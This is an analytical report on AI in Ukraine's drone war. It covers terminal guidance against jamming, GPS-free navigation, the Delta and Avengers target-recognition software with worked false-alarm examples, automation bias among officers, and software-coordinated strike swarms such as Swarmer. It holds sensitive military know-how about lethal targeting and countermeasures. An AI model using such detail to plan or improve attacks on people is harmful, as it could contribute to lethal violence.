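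The Fourth Law says that the TFL-1 makes missions two to five times more successful. That would raise Azhnyuk's 10 percent to between 20 and 50 percent, well below the Bumblebee's 70 percent. The fivefold figure can only apply to crews who succeeded at most 20 percent of the time without the TFL-1, because any higher starting rate would give a result above 100 percent.

The company says the TFL-1 adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone. If the drone then hits twice as often, each hit costs 40 to 45 percent less. Ukraine would therefore have good reason to buy such modules even if the manufacturers greatly exaggerated their hit rates.

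AI targeting probably helps skilled pilots the least and may help beginners much more. A Khartiia captain and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* cites data from the British military broadcaster Forces News that AI-assisted targeting can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. Serhii, a Bumblebee pilot in Khartiia, says that the drone at first needed a professional but that a "newbie" can now fly it. Even if the software is less accurate than an expert with a clear picture, it can be much better than a novice or an expert who has lost the video feed.

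No outside organisation appears to have published a hit rate for AI-guided FPV drones in 2026. The nearest figures measure other things:

- **Mid-range drones:** RSIS reports 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, as assessed by analysts. This is good evidence that the drones hit trucks regularly, but without the number of launches it doesn't give a success rate.
- **Long-range drones:** RUSI found that about 10 percent of attacking drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. These drones must first get past air defences, which terminal guidance does nothing about.

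Outside observers have nevertheless become more favourable. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both sides were struggling to develop and use drones with machine learning. Around the same time, Euromaidan Press wrote that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't reliably hit moving targets. A Bumblebee test pilot says one of them had stopped a moving Russian truck in January 2025, but a few successes don't show that the drones were reliable. By July 2026 Axe was writing that AI guidance had "largely solved" the jamming problem. The published figures don't quite support that claim, though the strikes on trucks lend it some support.

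Russian analysts, who have no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, also took the Bumblebee seriously. In May 2025 Aleksandr Lyubimov wrote in a 49-page report for a Russian ultranationalist group that there were no effective countermeasures and that he expected none soon. Lyubimov organises combat-drone exhibitions, so he may benefit from alarming his readers, but he also listed the drone's flaws. Terminal guidance is only one reason the drone is hard to counter. Its radio also hops between frequencies and has backup links, which help the pilot stay in contact.

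### What can still go wrong

A drone that survives jamming may still fail to stop its target. The New York Times reports that in April 2025 Bumblebee drones attacked a Russian armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and a lot of protective material. The first drone hit the vehicle without stopping it, and a second immobilised it.

Crews sometimes send several drones to get through cover. Serhii described an attack on a howitzer in a log-roofed bunker inside Russia. One Bumblebee set fire to the camouflage netting and another broke through the roof. An ordinary FPV drone then flew in through the hole, and a third Bumblebee scattered small mines around the site. The crews timed the strikes no more than two minutes apart.

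Darkness is a more basic problem for software that steers by camera. The Bumblebees of 2025 had no night cameras and flew only by day. Serhii said a new version with night optics was on the way. A photograph from April 2026 in Litnarovych's article shows a Ukrainian soldier with a "new model" of the Marsianin ("Martian"), the Russian nickname for the Bumblebee. This may be the night version, but the caption doesn't mention its cameras.

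Weather affects both hand-flown and AI-guided drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* reports that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate the city in rain or fog, compared with at most 10 when drones had clear visibility. Terminal guidance wouldn't have eliminated that difference, because a pilot can't mark a target that the camera doesn't show. Lyubimov also considered the Bumblebee poorly protected against bad weather.

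Clutter can make the software lose its lock on the target. In NORDA's test, the car never drove behind a tree, wove through traffic or passed a row of parked cars. If it had, the software might have lost sight of it or started to follow a similar car nearby. A pilot who still has a link can correct this by marking the target again. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't, and the drone may attack the wrong vehicle.

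If a pilot mistakes a wooden decoy for a real tank and marks it, software that only follows images will fly the drone into the decoy. Recognition software could warn the pilot, but it could also make the same mistake and draw his attention to the decoy. A Fourth Law engineer called Denys told WhoWhatWhy that his company's system could tell trucks, decoys and tanks apart. He gave no error rate, and one would be hard to keep accurate because Russia can change its decoys after seeing which ones fail.

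The Russians can also shoot the drone down. Soldiers who faced the early Bumblebees reported that this was the only sure way to stop one. Denys says troops on the ground can use a shotgun or try to outrun the drone, but they won't see or hear it until it's almost too late. Robert Hamilton, a former US Army officer and think-tank researcher, expects Russia to find a better answer eventually. He points to the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a much larger drone that served Ukraine well in early 2022 until Russia learned to shoot it down. The comparison is imperfect because an army can lose many cheap drones and keep attacking. Still, jammers once seemed a good answer to FPV drones, and Ukraine found ways around them in only a couple of years.

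### The alternative: a cable

Fibre-optic drones get around jamming without autonomy. Video and commands travel through a cable, so the pilot sees the target and steers until impact. If a civilian car pulls up next to the target, the pilot can turn the drone away, even in the last few seconds. This is a legal and ethical advantage over a drone that has lost its link.

However, the cable adds weight and has a limited length, and if it breaks, the pilot loses control completely. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* notes that an autonomous weapon could in theory avoid all of these problems as well as jamming. Terminal guidance already avoids most of them, but the pilot gives up control near the end of the attack.

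*Winning* (2026), from the American military-news site StrategyPage, says that fibre-optic cables guided 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's in April. These percentages are hard to check. If they are even roughly right, Ukraine was flying hundreds of thousands of cable-guided drones a year, many times the number of modules that NORDA had supplied by the end of 2025. Many units seem to have preferred a clumsy drone that a pilot controls to the end, or found it easier to get.

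### Finding the way without GPS

Terminal guidance is useful only if the drone first gets near its target. On a short FPV flight, the pilot can usually navigate by video. A long-range drone may have to fly for hours through areas where Russia has blocked satellite navigation, often on a zigzag course to avoid air defences. Ukraine has therefore fitted some drones with software that navigates by camera.

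One method is to compare the ground below with a stored map. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says this can give a precise position by day and by night. Software from Vermeer, an American company, works out the drone's position by matching views from several cameras to a three-dimensional map of the terrain. It works at up to 218 miles an hour (350 km/h) and can't be jammed because it neither sends nor receives a signal. By summer 2025, Ukrainian units were attaching Vermeer's modules to drones that strike targets in Russia, according to The New York Times. The company says the modules have guided drones to verified hits but won't discuss particular attacks.

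The Bumblebee uses another method, visual inertial odometry, which uses changes in the camera picture and readings from motion sensors to estimate how far the drone has moved. This doesn't require a map, but small errors add up over a long flight. Map matching can correct them, but only where the camera can see distinctive ground. Fog, low cloud or fresh snow could hide landmarks, and featureless fields and open water have few.

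Camera navigation can bring a drone to a port or a fuel depot, but it doesn't choose a target and can leave the drone slightly off course. "You miss a target by a little bit, and your mission is wasted," X-Drone's founder said of 500 km flights. His company adds recognition software for the end of the route, so a drone that arrives near an oil tank can find the tank on its own.

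## How does AI sort the army's drone footage?

Recognition software draws coloured frames around possible targets in live drone video, so soldiers know which of many screens to look at. The army films far more than people could watch. In March, Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) put the number of Ukrainian drones in the air at more than 9,000. In June, the German broadcaster DW reported that Ukraine had opened an archive of over two million hours (228 years) of combat footage to its allies. The archive grows by more than five terabytes a day.

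Most of the sorting happens inside Delta, the army's battlefield software. A part of Delta called Vezha carries the live video, and recognition software called Avengers examines it.

### From the drone to the strike team

Delta began as a shared digital map. In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was using drones to find artillery targets in eastern Ukraine, but each sighting had to pass through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire. The group built Delta to solve this problem, with money from NATO, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). The army largely stuck to paper maps and radios until the full-scale invasion.

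Delta now combines drone video with radio intercepts and satellite images. In one case it connected scattered sightings that meant little on their own and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. An officer can also click on a howitzer on the map to see when it was first spotted, how many times Ukrainian units have attacked it and which ones did. This helps the next unit avoid striking a wreck or repeating a tactic that failed.

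Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the 411th Separate Battalion built Vezha as its own tool, and the ministry's Innovation Center then worked with other teams to make it part of Delta. Vezha lets drone crews, artillery and command centres share live video without relying on outside streaming services, according to Militarnyi's *Vezha streaming module is now available in DELTA situational awareness system*.

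Some recognition software runs on the drone or at its control station and draws boxes and probable labels on the crew's screen, according to *Borrow What Works*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Avengers instead examines video from many Vezha feeds in the background. Vezha offers far more feeds than anyone can display at once.

Méheut and Konovalova describe a strike from the underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment, on the eastern front. With a few details about Vezha from the Modern War Institute, the steps are:

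1. A drone films a tree line. Its crew or their commander has decided where to send it.
2. The live video reaches the command post. Soldiers can select feeds by unit, location or mission, so people also decide what to watch.
3. Software draws frames on the video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two are hard to tell apart. A red frame appears around a Russian soldier running along the trees. No person decides anything at this step.
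4. A duty officer accepts the highlight and enters the soldier's coordinates. Delta automatically places a diamond on the map, which all units in the area can see.
5. Within minutes, three attack drones are in the air. Somebody decided to send them, but the article doesn't make clear who.
6. The first drone misses. The duty officer decides to try again and sends the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units.

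A pilot normally makes one more decision, because they have to find the target on the attack drone's own camera before hitting it or marking it for terminal guidance. The article doesn't report whether the soldier survived or name the software that drew the frames, though it was most likely Avengers.

### Where does the figure of 50,000 come from?

No official Ukrainian statement appears to contain the claim that AI classifies about 50,000 drone images a day. The closest match is a 2025 presentation in Lviv by Yurii Myronenko, then deputy defence minister. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, he said that fixed-wing drones along the front generate over 50,000 video streams each month. If the claim came from this presentation, someone changed video streams to images and months to days.

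Other outlets have altered the figure in smaller ways. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that Vezha works on "roughly 50,000 streams" but gives no period, so a reader could easily assume the figure is daily. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* attributed the streams to unmanned systems in general instead of fixed-wing drones.

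A stream is a continuous broadcast that may last minutes or hours, so it is far larger than a single image. At 25 frames per second, one hour of video contains 90,000 images, so 50,000 images would be only 33 minutes of video from one drone. Even if the software checked one frame per second, 50,000 images would cover about 14 hours of video, a tiny part of what thousands of drones film in a day.

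Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also published figures for detections and hits. In the ministry's *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, the deputy minister of that name gives the number of vehicles and other equipment that Avengers detected in video from drones and fixed cameras. *Data-driven warfare*, from Euromaidan Press, reports how many destroyed and damaged targets the army verified in Delta during the first two months after the system's full adoption. The latest count of streams comes from a ministry release of 10 August 2026, which Rozouvan (2026) cites in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, an article for the defence publisher Janes.

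| Published figure | What it counts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 a week (2024) | Equipment detected by Avengers | 1,700 |
| Over 50,000 a month (2025) | Video streams from fixed-wing drones | 1,700 |
| Over 130,000 in two months (August–October 2025) | Targets destroyed or damaged, a quarter of them people | 2,100 |
| Over 100,000 a month (August 2026) | Drone video streams processed by the software | 3,300 |

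The first two daily averages match by coincidence. They come from different years, and the number of detections varies from stream to stream. A drone may produce none over an empty field or hundreds over a busy road.

At 12,000 detections a week, Avengers would make more than 600,000 a year. Russia almost certainly doesn't have that many vehicles and guns near the front, so the software must be counting many of them repeatedly as different drones film them on different days.

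Soldiers using Vezha once identified and categorised over 4,000 "intelligence targets" a day, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian forces battlefield drone video boost*. Automatic detection in the video was still under development, so people presumably found most of these by eye. That is over 28,000 a week, more than twice the weekly number that Avengers detected in 2024. This doesn't prove that people find more than the software, because an intelligence target could also be a trench, a dugout or a group of soldiers.

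The number of streams seems to have doubled between 2025 and August 2026, but some of the increase may be because the 2025 figure covers only fixed-wing drones, while the 2026 figure covers drones in general. The software probably doesn't process every stream. If the 9,000 drones in the air each sent one stream a day, 100,000 streams a month would be little more than a third of the total.

### What do 70 percent and 2.2 seconds measure?

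The Avengers software can identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds, according to *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The Modern War Institute specifies that the 70 percent refers to equipment visible in processed video. Engineers call this measure recall, meaning the share of real targets in the footage that the software finds.

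The 70 percent figure covers only equipment in video that reached Avengers, not all of Russia's equipment. It leaves out a tank in a barn, for example, or a truck that no drone filmed. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many vehicles a video contains, usually because people have labelled them. If the labellers overlooked a well-hidden gun, the software's recall doesn't fall when it overlooks the gun too.

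A single average can also hide large differences in reliability. Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, says that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but it probably detects them less reliably than it detects a truck on an open road at noon.

Officials have worded the claim in different ways. In October 2025 Denys Shmyhal, the defence minister at the time, spoke of 70 percent accuracy for "unique" units of equipment, Euromaidan Press reports. "Unique" suggests that each vehicle counts once, however long it's on screen. This makes sense because a tank that is visible for a minute appears in 1,500 frames, and the software needs to detect it in only a few of them. The ministry's other statements suggest that "accuracy" means recall, the share of vehicles that the software detects, though it could also mean precision, the share of highlights that are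 correct.

The reported detection rate has stayed at 70 percent while the task has grown. Shmyhal said that night-time detection was still in development. By August 2026 the system was detecting about 70 percent of targets by day and night, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, and its training data included infantry as well as equipment. (Companies and allies can train their own software on this data through a platform called Avengers Labs.) Finding 70 percent of a harder set of targets would be progress, but the ministry may be repeating an old result. That same month Danylo Tsvok, who heads its AI centre, still gave 70 percent for "enemy hardware" and 2.2 seconds in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

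Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. In late 2024 the ministry declined to provide information about Avengers, according to *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters report reprinted in West Hawaii Today.

The 2.2-second figure is even vaguer. Shmyhal called it an average, but Digital State writes "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make it a best case. Neither explains when the timing starts, which could be when a vehicle enters the picture or only when the video reaches the server. Either way, the figure covers only the computer's part of the work. A drone must first fly to the right place, and an officer must then notice the frame, check it and decide what to do.

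Those human steps take much longer. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that it used to take at least 20 minutes from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery round. It now takes three to five minutes, so 2.2 seconds is about 1 percent of the total. Recognition software can't explain most of this improvement, because both times are measured from the unit's report, which comes after the position has been detected. A shared map that replaces a chain of radio calls is a better explanation.

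### How few errors can produce many false alarms

Recall doesn't measure how often the software highlights something that isn't a target. A program that highlighted every object would have 100 percent recall but be useless. No public source appears to give a false-alarm rate for Avengers.

Zvook, a Ukrainian network that detects drones by their sound and sends the results to Delta, has a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent, according to The Decoder's summary of a CSIS report. This could mean that 1.6 percent of alarms are false or that the system raises an alarm 1.6 percent of the time when there is no drone, and these are very different when real targets are rare.

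In an example with invented numbers, a detector checks 100,000 short video clips in a day, and 100 of them show a Russian vehicle. With a recall of 70 percent, it flags 70 of those clips and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 clips, which is 999 false alarms. The duty officer therefore gets 1,069 alerts, and only about one in 15 is real, even though the detector handled 99 percent of the clips correctly.

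The result changes if the detector makes fewer mistakes or if vehicles are more common. All the numbers in this table are invented too, and each case has 100,000 clips and a recall of 70 percent:

| Invented case | Clips with a vehicle | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet forest, 1% of empty clips flagged | 100 | 70 | 999 | 7% |
| Quiet forest, 0.1% of empty clips flagged | 100 | 70 | 100 | 41% |
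| Busy supply road, 1% of empty clips flagged | 5,000 | 3,500 | 950 | 79% |

The same software can be mostly right over a supply road and mostly wrong over a forest. An officer who learned to trust it in one sector could be badly misled in another. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the software flag only what it scores as very likely to be a target, but it will then miss more real targets. Ukraine may have accepted a recall of 70 percent partly to keep false alarms down.

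Many false alarms are harmless, such as a frame around a tree stump, but others could mark a farmer's tractor, a civilian car or a Ukrainian vehicle. Orange frames at the command post mark cases where friend and foe are hard to tell apart, but Méheut and Konovalova mention no colour for civilians. If the software has no such category, the duty officer has to recognise civilians without its help.

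### What highlights do to human judgment

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Avengers reduces errors caused by fatigue. That is plausible, because a person who has watched treetops for six hours will miss things, while software doesn't tire. The software can also examine feeds that nobody is watching. A Ukrainian officer who goes by Crow told Méheut and Konovalova that AI helped his side spot vehicles very quickly at a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, where Ukrainian drone crews inflicted heavy simulated losses on the alliance's formations. But the exercise tested the whole Ukrainian system, including its skilled crews, so its results don't isolate the AI's contribution.

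Frontliner's *AI soldier* reports that AI has also cut the time needed for tactical decisions from hours to minutes. This is a much larger saving than the Khartiia officer described, but the two may refer to different kinds of decision.

The main risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of looking for oneself. An officer may accept a wrong highlight, especially after a long run of correct ones, or overlook a target because the software didn't highlight it.

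The 30 percent of targets that Avengers misses probably include the best-hidden equipment, which is often what Ukraine most wants to find. Khartiia's analysts find hideouts from small clues such as litter, which software trained to label tanks, guns and soldiers might not highlight. If officers use the time the software saves to search the unmarked parts of the video, the army finds more than it did before. If they check only the marked parts, it may find more vehicles in the open but miss some hidden ones that it would have found before.

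Several drones filming the same place can detect some vehicles that a single drone would miss. If three drones each had an independent 70 percent chance of detecting a vehicle, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But a good camouflage net would probably hide the vehicle from all three, so the real improvement is smaller.

Mistakes in what the software highlights are hardest to catch when the picture is poor. The software can help find targets by spotting them before the person at the screen does, as in Martyshchenko's article, but that person can't check a label without seeing the target. The drone would have to fly closer before anyone could confirm the target, which takes time and may alert the Russians.

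Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect. If 14 out of 15 alerts are wrong, as in the invented forest example, officers will soon start ignoring alerts, including the real one. Whether Ukrainian officers trust Avengers too much or too little therefore depends partly on its false-alarm rate, which isn't public.

Delta can also make a mistake look more certain than it was. Once an officer logs a target, other units see a diamond on the map. Three units that see the same diamond may think they are confirming each other, though they all depend on one officer's reading of one video. Officers reduce this risk when they also share the footage, as the duty officer did after the first drone missed.

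Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that AI detects a target and recommends an attack, but that the operator decides. Recommending an attack gives the software a stronger role than just drawing a frame, because an operator who holds fire must now disagree with a recommendation. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, and a quick glance at a coloured frame may not meet that requirement.

Pressure to act quickly makes a careful check less likely. A running soldier can reach cover in seconds, and Tsvok told Méheut and Konovalova that the side that decides faster will have the advantage. His centre has developed SPECTR, an AI assistant that answers questions using data from Delta and other software. As of August 2026, commanders were soon to test it for planning attacks. Automation bias could then affect where and how they attack, as well as the search for targets.

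UNITED24 Media reports that Tsvok wants such systems to explain why they propose an action. The models are still black boxes, according to CSIS findings reported by The Decoder, so an officer can see what the software has labelled but not why. Explanations would help an officer who has time to check them against the video, but they could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, particularly to an officer who has only a few seconds.

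No published study appears to have measured automation bias among Ukrainian drone analysts. The army could test for it by giving officers old footage with known targets, turning highlights on for only some of them, and including a few deliberate errors among the highlights. The Strategist reports that Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law has called for standard benchmarks for AI-enabled drones. A benchmark for the software alone would measure how many targets it finds, but not how many an officer stops noticing when using it.

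## Can Ukraine's drones attack as a swarm?

In combat, Ukraine has used small swarms of drones that divide the work among themselves. A typical swarm has three drones, and the largest that their developer has described had eight to ten. Each FPV drone normally needs its own pilot, and The New York Times reports that the flight from launch to final approach often takes more than 20 minutes. When Russian soldiers advance in large numbers, those who survive one drone can escape before the next arrives. A swarm would let a few people strike many times in quick succession.

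### What counts as a swarm

People use "swarm" for three different things. The simplest is a mass launch, in which many drones fly at once but each follows its own route or has its own pilot. Russia launched 502 Shahed long-range attack drones and decoys in one night in early September 2025, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Ukraine starts using AI-powered drone swarms to attack Russian positions, WSJ says*. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov writes that there is no public evidence of Shaheds dividing targets among themselves in flight or reorganising after losses.

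Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb was also a mass launch. On 1 June 2025, 117 FPV drones attacked air bases deep inside Russia, and Veselov attributes the result to 18 months of preparation rather than to coordination between the drones. Drones can even strike in a set order without communicating if people plan the timing, as they did for Khartiia's attack on the howitzer bunker.

Multi-drone control means one person manages several drones. Software may fly them most of the way, but the operator still decides what each one does.

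In a swarm, software also divides the work among the drones. Martyshchenko writes that the drones' ability to cooperate matters, not their number. The difference is clearest when the enemy shoots down a drone. In a mass launch, no other drone attacks its target unless the planners sent a spare. Under multi-drone control, the operator has to notice the loss and send another drone. In a swarm, the software gives the task to a drone that is still flying.

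Some experts define a swarm more strictly. Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the swarm-software company Swarmer, requires every drone to have full information about all the others and to be able to make decisions without a leader, according to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, defines swarming as AI coordinating several drones to strike a target without operator involvement. He said in July that such software exists but "is not combat proven yet", according to *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026). Swarmer says its software has been in combat since April 2024. Both statements can be true if Pavlenko doesn't count attacks in which an operator marks the targets.

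### Five drones in turn, or five at once

Suppose a drone needs 20 minutes to reach its target and the pilot spends the last two on the final attack. A pilot who flies five drones one after another can hit at most one target every 20 minutes. If software flies all five to a waiting point near the target, the pilot only has to fly the final attacks, which take two minutes each.

| Arrangement | First strike | Fifth strike | Time between strikes |
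|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot flies five drones in turn | 20 minutes | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Software sends five drones together after the sighting | 20 minutes | 28 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Five drones are already waiting nearby | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

If one drone strikes every 20 minutes, soldiers walking at 5 km/h can cover about 1.7 km between strikes, so a group that starts a kilometre from a Ukrainian trench could reach it before the second strike. They would cover only about 170 metres between strikes if the drones came every two minutes.

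Five pilots with five ordinary drones could strike just as quickly, so the software mainly reduces the number of pilots needed. The last row is also optimistic, because hovering drains a drone's battery and many AI-enhanced drones have short flight times. Crews would need either good warning of an attack or drones stored close to the front. The New York Times suggests the latter, with quadcopters kept in boxes until a single operator launches them.

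### Pasika and other systems with one operator

The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering makes Pasika ("apiary"), which combines radio modems with software that can launch drones, fly them to a point on the map and keep them hovering there. The drones don't need satellite navigation because they find their position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals sent from several known places. One pilot can manage dozens of drones this way, but only until the attack begins.

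Pilots can also pass drones to each other through a shared app. A pilot who has just used up a drone can take over another already near the target, no matter who launched it.

In 2025 a New York Times reporter watched drone crews just back from the front learn to use the system over a hayfield. The pilots took turns ordering drones to take off and gather about a mile (1.6 km) away, and followed their progress on tablets without touching the controls. In the last exercise, which was practice for a massed attack, a pilot who goes by Kara had her team send two drones to a waiting point over another field, and a second team sent three more. Pilots were then to take control of all five and fly them by hand towards their targets.

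That is multi-drone control rather than a swarm, because pilots choose the targets and carry out the attacks. Relying on pilots also leaves the drones exposed to jamming near the target, unless they have terminal guidance. The exercise took place in a quiet field, and the article doesn't describe a Pasika attack in combat.

A similar system was carrying cargo at the front by November 2026, according to *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies by hand only in the final minutes.

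The ministry says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system, but doesn't give the number of deliveries or the size of the groups. It also says that flying without GPS makes the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. That is too strong, because in the same announcement the ministry credits secure communications with keeping the drones on course, and Russia can try to jam those communications.

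The same approach works for bombers. In August, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) described how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has one operator run a raid by five bombers. The unit says it does this to save manpower.

### Swarmer

Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company that listed on the Nasdaq in March 2026, makes software for other companies' drones. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal described the software's use in combat. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of that report, a typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. Each bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs.

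An attack goes roughly like this:

1. The operator chooses an area for the group to search.
2. The reconnaissance drone films the area and sends back video.
3. The operator marks targets in the video and orders the strike.
4. The software works out which bomber attacks and when, using each one's distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs.
5. The bombers keep attacking until the software recognises that the target is destroyed, unless the operator aborts the mission.

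The fourth step, in which the software matches drones to targets, makes this a swarm. Alex Fink, who heads Swarmer's American business, told investors in May that the software does this because it can judge better than the operator which drone is most likely to hit. "That was not a decision for the operator to make," he said, according to MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

Fink said that Swarmer's early missions were mostly reconnaissance and mine-laying. In the first bombing missions, software flew the drones to the area and back, but a pilot took over each drone to release its bombs. Under this report's definitions, those missions were multi-drone control. Fink described missions with marked targets and automatic assignment as the main kind by May 2026.

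A person approves the target, but the bombers may make several passes after a single order. The operator can message them only once a minute, which limits the enemy's chances to interfere. An order to stop could therefore take up to a minute to reach them, even if the soldiers below were surrendering.

Kupriienko has described a looser arrangement, in which someone would send ten drones to an area containing tanks or jamming equipment, with orders to find and strike them. That person would be responsible for making sure no civilians were there, as an officer is when ordering rocket artillery to fire. If nobody approved the individual targets, these drones would be autonomous weapons. Kupriienko offered this as an example, and Fink told AFP in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* that Swarmer doesn't want its systems to decide what is a valid target. But the company has demonstrated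 what it calls an autonomous "seek-and-hit" operation in Japan, so it is at least working on the technology.

A typical group of three drones reduces the crew needed by less than the word "swarm" suggests, because it still takes an operator, a planner and a navigator to run it. By comparison, Lipa and his navigator operated a single Bumblebee. The reduction would be large only if the same three people could run ten drones or more.

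### What had reached combat by late 2026?

| System or attack | Drones at once | Who or what divides the work | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian raid, September 2025 | 502, including decoys | Planners | Mass launch |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | 117 | Planners | Mass launch |
| Pasika | 5 in the training exercise | Pilots | Multi-drone control |
| Ministry's cargo system | Not published | Operator | Multi-drone control |
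| Lasar's Group | 5 | Operator | Multi-drone control |
| Swarmer | Usually 3, later up to 8–10 | Software, after the operator marks targets | Swarm |

The larger drone counts cited for Swarmer come from tests and design targets. By September 2025 the company had tested its software with up to 25 drones and was preparing a test with 100. Kupriienko also gives a figure of 690, which is how many drones the software is designed to manage. Veselov wrote in August 2026 that combat use was still on a small, tactical scale.

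The drones in the groups of eight to ten were also fairly large. In spring 2026 Kupriienko said Swarmer had spent the past six or seven months preparing its software for groups of ten or more FPV drones. Swarmer's system, which has the best claim to be a swarm, therefore began with bombers, although the 20-minute problem is worst for FPV pilots.

Swarmer says that its platform has flown more than 100,000 combat missions with nearly 50 military units, but that total could include many flights in which a pilot flew a single drone in the ordinary way. According to its company profile on MarketBeat, drones with Swarmer's operating system flew these missions "at varying degrees of autonomy". Fink told investors that the basic operating system handles encryption, messages and video but has no autonomous functions.

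A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used Swarmer's technology more than 100 times. If all 50 units had used it that often, they would have flown about 5,000 missions, a twentieth of the company's total. This estimate is rough, since some units surely used it more than others and the officer's figure dates from 2025. The company's total has also been imprecise lately. DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025) put it at 82,000, and it had passed 100,000 by the following spring. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) still gave it as "over 100,000" in August.

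Swarmer's accounts also suggest limited new use. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $20,325, and it expects no more revenue from what was once its largest Ukrainian customer. The company normally records income from a licence when a customer activates it, so few customers can have activated paid licences in that quarter. Fink says revenue lags behind adoption. In May, the company announced a $2.86 million contract with Meta Bureau, a drone maker in Kyiv.

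Officials are cautious too. In May Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AFP that swarms were "in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said existing projects were growing but not large-scale, and that mass deployment was possible "in the coming years". Both men have reason to promote Ukrainian technology, which makes their caution more convincing.

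### Zaluzhnyi's forecast

General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, is said to have predicted that hundreds of machines will attack at once from air, land and sea, but the original source is hard to find. Chatham House's *Ukrainian ambassador Valerii Zaluzhnyi says future wars will require ‘technological alliances’* (2026), a news release about his speech in London that February, quotes him on future wars fought by "autonomous and semi-autonomous robotic systems" but gives no numbers. He has also said that an era of autonomous warfare will begin around 2027, according to Euromaidan Press.

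Ukraine has already carried out parts of such an attack separately. Spiderweb involved more than a hundred drones. Khartiia's attack north of Kharkiv combined ground robots with 50 aerial drones, according to 404 Media, and the Kinburn Spit landing combined sea and land. But people assigned the tasks in these operations. When software assigned them, the groups had at most about ten drones, all aerial.

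Including ground robots in a swarm looks especially difficult. Kupriienko says that Swarmer connected its software to ground robots two years ago, but that navigation is still a major challenge. UNITED24 Media reports that experts who spoke to the Journal called even small groups a milestone and swarms of hundreds a future objective. In *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, Tsvok says that smart weapons could operate together across a networked battlefield within three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. Reaching the scale of attack in Zaluzhnyi's forecast by 2027 would require much faster progress.

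### Why bigger swarms are hard

Communication is the most basic obstacle. A swarm depends less on the link to a pilot, but its drones have to communicate with each other. The number of pairs rises quickly with the size of the swarm, from three among three drones to 45 among ten and more than 237,000 among 690. One message can reach many drones, so each pair doesn't need its own radio link, but traffic still grows quickly if every drone has to know everything about all the others. Jamming could also split a swarm in two. Each part might then treat the other as lost and attack the same target, or leave a target to drones that never received the task. In April Swarmer announced a partnership with HIMERA, a Ukrainian maker of jam-resistant radios, to strengthen these links.

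Drones also have to avoid each other. At 31 metres a second, the top speed of a small attack drone, two drones flying head-on close a 60-metre gap in about a second. If a system updates their positions four times a second, each one moves nearly eight metres between updates, and errors in position add to the risk. Swarmer's drones keep their distance but choose their own paths, so that they don't present one large target. Keeping apart becomes harder when several converge on the same building. In May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert reported a group of six Russian drones with different-coloured wings so that they could recognise each other.

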